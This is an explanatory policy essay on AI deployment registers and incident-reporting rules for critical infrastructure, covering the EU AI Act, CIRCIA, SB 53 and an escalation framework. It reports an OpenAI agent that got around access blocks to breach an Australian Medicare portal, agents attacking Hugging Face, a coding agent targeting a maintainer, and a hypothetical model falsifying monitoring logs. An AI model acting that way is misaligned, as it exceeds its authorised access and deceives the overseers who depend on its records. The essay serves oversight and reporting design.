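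By contrast, Kierans and colleagues argue that documentation protects companies, because a developer that has recorded its tests and decisions can show that it took reasonable care. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a record of precautions taken before a fire helps the tunnel company in court, while a frank account of what went wrong, written afterwards, helps the injured driver.

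A register of deployments mostly needs facts that carry less legal risk for the company disclosing them, such as the system's version, its authority to act and who tested it. The exception is an entry of "absent" under verification, which a claimant could use as evidence of carelessness. But a company that knows it will have to record missing verification also has a reason to commission a test.

McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. That might well make one company's next product safer, but it wouldn't protect a second tunnel with the same controller, and the injured driver might never see the evidence. Confidential reports to an independent body, like those pilots send to NASA, would share the lessons more widely.

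### What registers reveal

Registers could provide some of the missing information, but the EU database will reveal little about infrastructure. The EU AI Act requires providers to register most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III in this database before selling them or putting them into service. *Article 49* of the Act excludes the critical-infrastructure entry from this requirement. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the database, safety components for road traffic, digital infrastructure and the main utilities belong in national databases instead.

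A plausible reason for this is security, since a central list of AI controllers in tunnels and waterworks would interest an attacker. But a researcher who wants to find every country that uses a faulty controller cannot search one database and would have to approach up to 27 national authorities.

The duty to register also falls mainly on providers. Deployers have to register their use of a system only if they are public bodies, so a private tunnel company wouldn't have to. Assuming the ventilation controller is high-risk, its vendor might make one entry in the national database even if 30 tunnels used it. That entry would show that the product exists, but not where it is in use or who has tested it on site.

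The contents of the national entries are also uncertain. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* page lists what providers must submit and keep up to date, but the list applies to registrations under Article 49(1), which excludes critical infrastructure. National authorities with discretion over the contents could ask for the software version, the sites and the verification status.

Providers must also register an Annex III system if they have concluded that it isn't high-risk under one of the Act's exemptions. Registration therefore doesn't prove that a system is dangerous or that anyone outside the company has approved it.

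American federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. These are close to a register of deployments, because each agency reports its own systems. According to the Future Society, the inventories include planned uses as well as current ones, so a researcher still has to check which systems are in use.

Some older registers outside AI are better models. McKernon and colleagues describe the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's registry of products that contain nuclear material, which records each device's design, radiation safety and limits on use. They also point out that a company registering as a business must name someone to receive legal papers. A similar field in an AI register would give an injured driver somebody to sue, even if it remained unclear who would finally pay. Their own proposal would require developers to confirm or update their entries twice a year, which is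 too slow for a vendor that changes its software every month.

The World Internet Conference's assessment gives a rough idea of how common such arrangements are. It graded 24 countries on public evidence up to 31 August 2026 and excluded military AI. The table shows how many countries had what the assessment describes as relatively stable arrangements, and the minimum required for that grade.

| Arrangement | Countries out of 24 | Minimum for the grade |
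|---|---|---|
| Registration and auditing of AI systems | 6 | A registration scheme with publicly searchable entries, and an audit or inspection since 2024 |
| Incident reporting | 6 | An official channel, a legal duty to report, and a published record of a specific incident since 2024 |
| Independent verification | 10 | An assessment or certification scheme, which may be voluntary, and either continuing supervision or published findings |
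| Boundaries of responsibility | About a quarter | Legal duties for at least four of five groups (developers, providers, deployers, users and regulators), and some enforcement or formal guidance |

The other 18 countries may still have registers, because a register that the public can't search doesn't meet the grade. A voluntary scheme and a single published result could be enough for a country to count as having independent verification, so outsiders may not check most AI systems in the ten countries with that grade. A country can also reach the grade for incident reporting without covering near misses.

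The responsibility figure is the least useful for determining who would pay, because it measures duties rather than compensation and the researchers counted only rules that specifically address AI. The tunnel company's country would get no credit for ordinary negligence law, even if that law would make the company compensate every injured driver.

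## Reporting thresholds and how they perform on real cases

Before anything goes wrong, a register shows which AI systems are in use. Most reporting rules apply afterwards, and each has a deadline and a trigger that determines what someone must report.

In a hypothetical blackout in January 2028, an AI controller at an electricity distributor misjudges the load on several lines and disconnects them. About 200,000 customers lose power for six hours. Nobody dies, and the controller was doing its assigned job and had not been hacked. The new rules on AI and cybersecurity would probably not require anyone to report this. Older rules on power cuts would, but the report might not mention AI.

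### What the EU counts as a serious incident

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report a "serious incident" to the authorities of the country where it happened. This is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of these outcomes:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
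- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider normally has 15 days to report the incident after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone died and 2 days for an irreversible disruption of infrastructure or a "widespread infringement". A widespread infringement is a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states. A provider that doesn't have all the facts in time can send an incomplete report first. Breaking these rules can cost it €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025).

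According to DLA Piper (2025), companies have complained that many of the definition's terms are vague or undefined. The European Commission tried to clarify them in draft guidance in September 2025. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) explains that a disruption is serious if, for example, it threatens lives, destroys key infrastructure, or disrupts social and economic activities. It is irreversible if nobody can reliably restore the service without a long delay, for instance because a power substation is permanently out of action or a hospital has lost its patient records.

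On this reading, the blackout is probably serious, but it isn't irreversible, because power returned the same day. A fault that destroyed a substation and left 5,000 customers on temporary generators for months could be both serious and irreversible. The two-day deadline therefore depends more on damage to equipment than on how many people lose power.

The blackout might still qualify through its effect on health. The draft guidance counts a hospital stay as serious harm, and an indirect link to the AI system is enough. If the blackout stopped a man's home ventilator and he spent the night in hospital, the provider would seem to have 15 days to report.

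All this assumes that the controller is high-risk, which it may not be if its provider successfully describes it as an optimiser.

The distributor must also tell the provider about a serious incident immediately, which the draft interprets as within 24 hours, and then tell the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, it takes over the provider's obligations. The provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could spoil the investigation. This would include installing a corrected controller before the next evening's peak in demand.

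### When another law takes over

The draft guidance also contains an exception that would remove most infrastructure incidents from Article 73. If another EU law already imposes equivalent reporting duties on the provider of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, the provider reports only breaches of fundamental rights under the AI Act and reports all other incidents under that other law.

For essential services such as energy, that law can be the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, which requires a report within 24 hours. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) gives the example of an AI system that discriminates against low-income areas when managing the power supply, which would require a report under the AI Act. If the controller in the blackout had repeatedly cut off poorer districts first, the AI regulator would hear about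 the discrimination, but not necessarily about the outage, and it wouldn't hear about the man with the ventilator.

The exception is useful because engineers who are restoring power shouldn't have to complete two forms about the same event, but it may leave the authority responsible for AI unaware of a large AI failure. The resilience directive calls for information about an incident's cause but not specifically about AI, so a distributor could truthfully write "control system fault". If five distributors in five countries wrote that, their regulators would have no easy way to discover that all five used the same controller.

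The Commission's draft reporting template for the AI Act includes a field for reports made under other laws, which would let an authority link reports of the same incident. But nobody would fill in that template for the blackout, so a question about AI on the energy sector's forms would be more useful.

In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) argue that the draft assumes one AI system fails on one occasion, so it misses harm that builds up or that several systems cause together. They cite pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which drove prices up by reacting to each other, without any company arranging it. They also warn that false data fed into networked AI systems could cause cascading power cuts.

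The Act's wording is broader than this criticism suggests, because it includes indirect causes. The harder problem is that nobody may know there is something to report. If two neighbouring distributors' controllers each responded appropriately to the other's switching but together caused the blackout, each provider could check its own logs and find no malfunction.

### California and New York

California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "critical safety incidents". They generally have 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré et al., 2026) puts the law's main thresholds at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

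The blackout injured far fewer than 50 people. Property damage would have to average $5,000 for each of the 200,000 customers to reach $1 billion, and spoiled food would amount to far less. The reporting duty also falls on the developer of a frontier model, so it wouldn't apply if the controller used a small model trained only on grid data.

According to Gomez and colleagues, one of SB 53's triggers requires no confirmed harm. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. If the controller ran on a frontier model that had falsified the logs its developer used to monitor it, the developer might have to report that even if there had been no outage.

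New York's RAISE Act, as amended, is close to California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the governor's office, it gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that one has occurred. The blackout probably wouldn't qualify in New York either, in which case the shorter deadline would make no difference.

### The American cyber incident rule

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) looks more promising because it applies to infrastructure companies themselves. The blackout would probably be a "substantial" incident, since it significantly disrupted operations. But according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), the incident must also jeopardise an information system, or the information on it, "without lawful authority". The event fails that condition because the distributor had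 authorised the controller to switch lines and nobody broke in.

If an attacker had caused the same blackout by changing the controller's settings, the distributor would have to report it within 72 hours. That distinction makes sense for CIRCIA, a law about attacks, because CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, can warn other companies about the attacker. But a faulty model can also affect other companies, and CIRCIA does not require the distributor to tell CISA about it.

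The final rule isn't in force yet. CISA sent it to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and it was still there on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review expects it to take effect in early 2027, but the final text could change who must report and what. On 9 November CISA also introduced a more detailed form for the reports it already receives. The new questions MeriTalk describes concern malware, hacking, social engineering, insider threats and attackers' techniques, none of which fits a simple controller error.

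The table puts the blackout through these rules and the two that cover power cuts.

| Rule | Deadline | Does the blackout qualify? | Would the report identify AI as the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for an irreversible disruption | No, under the draft guidance | No report |
| EU Critical Entities Resilience Directive | 24 hours | Yes, if the distributor is a designated critical entity | Only if the distributor mentions it |
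| California's SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No | No report |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Probably not | No report |
| CIRCIA | 72 hours | No, because nobody acted without authority | No report |
| US form DOE-417 | 6 hours for an outage on this scale | Yes | Only if the utility mentions it |

Only the rules on power cuts apply, because of the effect on customers. The simplest improvement would be to add a question to the power-cut reporting forms asking whether an AI system contributed. Utilities would send no extra reports, and regulators could find the AI cases among those they already receive.

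### Eight criteria for escalating an incident

Gomez and colleagues wanted to know whether reporting criteria detect the incidents they are meant to detect. They took ideas from AI law and from public health, finance, nuclear safety and cybersecurity, and reduced 27 possible considerations to eight criteria:

1. AI causation: was AI a cause, and how confident is the assessor?
2. Scope: does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military uses?
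3. Immediate escalation: did AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did someone copy a model's weights out of the developer's systems, or did the developer lose control of a model?
4. Pattern: does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones, so that they belong in a single assessment?
5. Harm: what kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic")?
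6. Spread: does containing the incident require international coordination?
7. Irreversibility: does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Near miss: did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that affects other systems or countries?

An assessor applies the criteria in order and reaches one of three results. "Escalate" means that countries need to coordinate a response, "alert" means that they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means that no international response is necessary. A discarded incident may still be serious, and a national authority may still need to know about it.

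An incident escalates if it meets the third criterion, or if it causes severe harm and spreads across borders. A near miss that reveals a wider weakness leads to an alert. Under these rules, the assessor would probably discard the blackout, because it affected one country and caused moderate harm. The near-miss criterion fits badly, since the blackout did happen. An alert would be more appropriate if distributors in other countries used the same controller, but the assessor would first have to find out who else had bought it.

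Gomez and colleagues considered including the affected sector and the system's autonomy, but rejected both. They argue that severe harm deserves the same response in any sector. That argument holds once harm has occurred, but it would be a poor reason to leave sector and autonomy out of a register, where they help a regulator predict which systems could cause severe harm.

### What happened in the ten test cases

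Gomez and colleagues then applied the criteria to ten incidents. They varied details of each case, such as the number of countries affected or the data available, to see when the result would change.

| Test case | Result |
|---|---|
| A group linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to spy on critical infrastructure | Escalate |
| Many users made sexualised images of people without their consent with Grok, xAI's chatbot | Escalate |
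| Security researchers reached an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert |
| Conversations with chatbots were linked to psychological harm | Escalate |
| A coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, with no confirmed role for AI | Discard |
| Israel's armed forces reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
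| OpenAI allegedly didn't alert authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded influence campaigns that used generative AI | Escalate |
| A Russian-linked network of websites planted disinformation for AI models to learn from | Escalate |

The criteria worked best for the espionage case, where the events were identifiable and AI's role was clear. They were harder to apply when harm came from huge numbers of small interactions. Grok's users made about 6,700 such images an hour at the peak. In the psychological cases, nobody could say for each one whether the harm would have happened without the chatbot. The fourth criterion let an assessor group related incidents and judge their total harm.

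The paper is inconsistent about why both groups of cases escalated. It attributes the escalation to their combined severity, but it also says that neither group reached level 4 in any single category of harm on the scale's measurable descriptions, and that the framework has no way to add up harm across categories. Under those rules, neither group should have escalated on severity. The conclusion that these harms were severe is reasonable, but it seems to have come from the authors' judgement and not from the criteria.

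Gomez and colleagues wrote the criteria, chose the ten cases and judged the results, and they acknowledge that other assessors might disagree with some of their decisions. No independent panel decided beforehand which cases deserved escalation, so the results (five escalations, two alerts and three discards) can't be turned into an accuracy rate. Two of the cases also overlap, since the Russian website network has the same AI Incident Database number as part of the influence campaign.

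None of the ten cases involves a utility, hospital or bank whose own AI system failed, which is the largest gap for infrastructure operators. The espionage case involves critical infrastructure only as a target. The military case shows only that an existing exclusion removes military targeting from consideration, however many people it harms.

A better test would be to have several groups of assessors who hadn't written the criteria classify the same 50 incidents, including some ordinary power cuts and hospital errors. If the groups often disagreed about the same incident, the wording would need revising before anyone tied a reporting deadline to it.

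### Four faults in the way triggers work

Gomez and colleagues identified four faults in existing rules from the ten cases. One is that many reporting triggers apply only after harm has occurred, even when a developer can see only the danger. For example, a developer might discover that someone has stolen a model's weights but never learn what the thief did with them. In public health, by contrast, countries must notify the World Health Organization of any case of smallpox, whether or not it has spread.

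Rules also tend to apply to incidents one at a time. SB 53 refers to "a single incident", and the AI Act has no working method for grouping related cases. The EU's financial rules group them, but only within one firm, so a faulty model that caused a small problem at each of twelve banks would still fall below the reporting threshold.

Some thresholds are difficult to test. Gomez and colleagues object that a developer can't tell from its own data whether someone has suffered "serious harm" to their health. The Commission's draft guidance helps by naming hospital treatment and other signs, but the developer still has no access to hospital records. SB 53 sets clear numerical thresholds, but they are so high that a cyber breach could affect 10,000 people and cause documented psychological harm without reaching them.

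The remaining fault is that the rules are written for events with a beginning and an end, while a standing condition continues. Gomez and colleagues use the term for harm that affects many people in small amounts. It differs from an OECD hazard because the harm is already happening. They cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. They also cite Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations, which found that fewer than one in 1,000 had severe potential to disempower the user, but that the share rose between late 2024 and late 2025.

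Neither figure shows how much of the harm AI caused, since some of those people would have been ill anyway, but both illustrate the reporting problem. If a continuing condition counts as an incident, the developer has to report it every day and the authority learns nothing new, but otherwise the authority may never hear about it.

### Monitoring against a tolerance

Gomez and colleagues propose setting a tolerance, a limit on acceptable harm, and reporting when harm exceeds it or rises unusually fast. Financial firms already monitor fraud this way. A bank expects some fraud every month and raises the alarm when losses exceed an agreed level.

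Under the proposal, companies would first agree on common categories of harm, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures measure different things. They would then collect data continuously instead of publishing occasional studies. Finally, someone would set limits for sudden spikes, sustained increases or particular kinds of harm.

The same method could work for a deployment that has no single start date. For example, engineers at a gas network write plans for opening and closing valves during repairs. Over two years, they begin one by one to draft these plans with a general-purpose AI assistant. The company never buys a system for this purpose, runs a pilot or sets a go-live date, so it has no date to enter in a register that requires one.

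A second engineer checks every plan. Before anyone used the assistant, these checks found a dangerous error in 8 of the 2,000 plans written each month. The company and its regulator could set two limits:

- 16 errors in one month, which would happen by chance in about one month in 120 if errors still occurred independently at the old rate;
- 66 errors in six months, against an expected 48, which has a similarly small probability in any given six months.

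If the monthly counts rise to 10, 11, 12, 12, 13 and 13, no single month reaches 16, but the company has to report because the six-month total is 71. The report has a clear date even though there is no clear date for the adoption that probably caused the errors.

These limits work only if the checks stay equally good. If the checkers come to trust the assistant, they may find fewer errors while more dangerous plans get through, and the falling count will look like an improvement. To deal with this, the company could have someone recheck 100 randomly chosen plans each month without using the assistant.

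The starting figure also matters, because if the company began counting in the second year, its baseline would already include the assistant's errors. Gomez and colleagues warn that without agreed definitions, developers will set their own baselines, and that reliable baselines will need much more data than anyone has now. A single gas company has an easier task because it can compare its valve plans with its own earlier ones.

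Regulators have begun to recommend parts of this. Spain's AI supervisory agency advises providers of high-risk systems to track safety indicators and use automatic alerts, according to Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance*. This advice wouldn't help the gas network much, because the developer may not know that anyone uses the assistant to plan valve operations.

### The Medicare portal

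AI can affect a public service that never adopted it, as a breach in Australia showed. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It reached both public and non-public files. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes this as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

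The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI said the agent accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, still called the situation "obviously unacceptable", because the agent had got around blocks on its access.

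Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, had not deployed the agent, so even a complete inventory of its own AI would not have listed it, and the agency had no proposed change to review. Any scheme that starts with the operator's deployments will miss cases like this, however good its thresholds are.

The reporting rules would do little better, even if the portal had been in Europe or America:

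- The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents separately from Article 73. But nobody died, no service stopped, and there was no sign of a breach of patients' rights.
- SB 53's deception trigger concerns a developer's own controls, whereas the agent got around a government website's. The incident also caused none of the deaths, injuries or property damage that the law's other triggers generally require.
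- CIRCIA fits best, because the access was unauthorised. However, the incident might not be "substantial", and the 72 hours would begin only when the portal's operator reasonably believed it had happened.

Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face was reportable under the EU AI Act, but that future incidents may not be. The Medicare breach is an example of an incident that might not be reportable.

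The eight criteria produce a more useful but still uncertain result. AI clearly caused the breach, and no exclusion applies. The case would escalate immediately if it counts as a loss of developer control, and OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend". But Gomez and colleagues assigned only an alert to the case of a coding agent that targeted a software maintainer, which they also filed under loss of control. Treating the Medicare case consistently would suggest an alert, because it was a near miss for portals with more sensitive data. Grouping it with the Hugging Face attack could justify something stronger than an alert.

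Any of these classifications would have depended on somebody passing on the facts. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the delays, based on documents that the government released in November:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gained access to the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed a Services Australia address for cybersecurity tips from the public |
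| 11 September | Agency staff noticed the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirmed that the portal had a weakness |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach |

OpenAI took 83 days to tell the agency, including at least 29 after its own staff had documented the breach. The government's systems hadn't detected the access, so for most of the summer only OpenAI had the evidence. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry", where the developer can see the dangerous event but has little incentive to report it, while the people who could assess the harm don't know it has happened. This is a strong argument for putting a duty on developers as well as on infrastructure operators. But the government then took nine days to pass one email to the right offices, and a duty on OpenAI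 wouldn't have prevented that delay.

### Broad and narrow triggers

A broad trigger would have covered the Medicare breach, but the report could have been lost among trivial ones. CISA estimated that its proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). If each sent one doubtful report a year, the agency would receive about 866 a day. At half an hour per report, handling them would take 54 people working eight hours every day. Many commenters on the rule asked for clearer definitions and a lighter burden.

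A narrow trigger keeps the number of reports manageable but can miss early signs of something worse. The Medicare breach came less than a month before the attack on Hugging Face. Judged by the number of people injured or the cost of the damage, the breach would not have looked important in June. Aviation deals with this problem by collecting reports of events that hurt nobody, but it relies on professionals who are used to reporting them.

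Infrastructure regulators could require reports of a short list of events even when they cause no harm, and set a tolerance for everything else. The list might include an AI system entering another organisation's computers without permission, continuing to operate equipment after someone orders it to stop, or disabling a safety device. A shift supervisor or a developer's security team could recognise each of these without predicting what might have followed. The operator would count minor errors each month and report them individually only if the count passed a set limit.

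With a 72-hour deadline, this list would have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach by about 15 August at the latest, 26 days before it sent the email. It wouldn't have produced a report in June, because OpenAI found the breach in a review of billions of past agent runs that it began only after the July attacks. A reporting rule would therefore also need to require companies to look for breaches.
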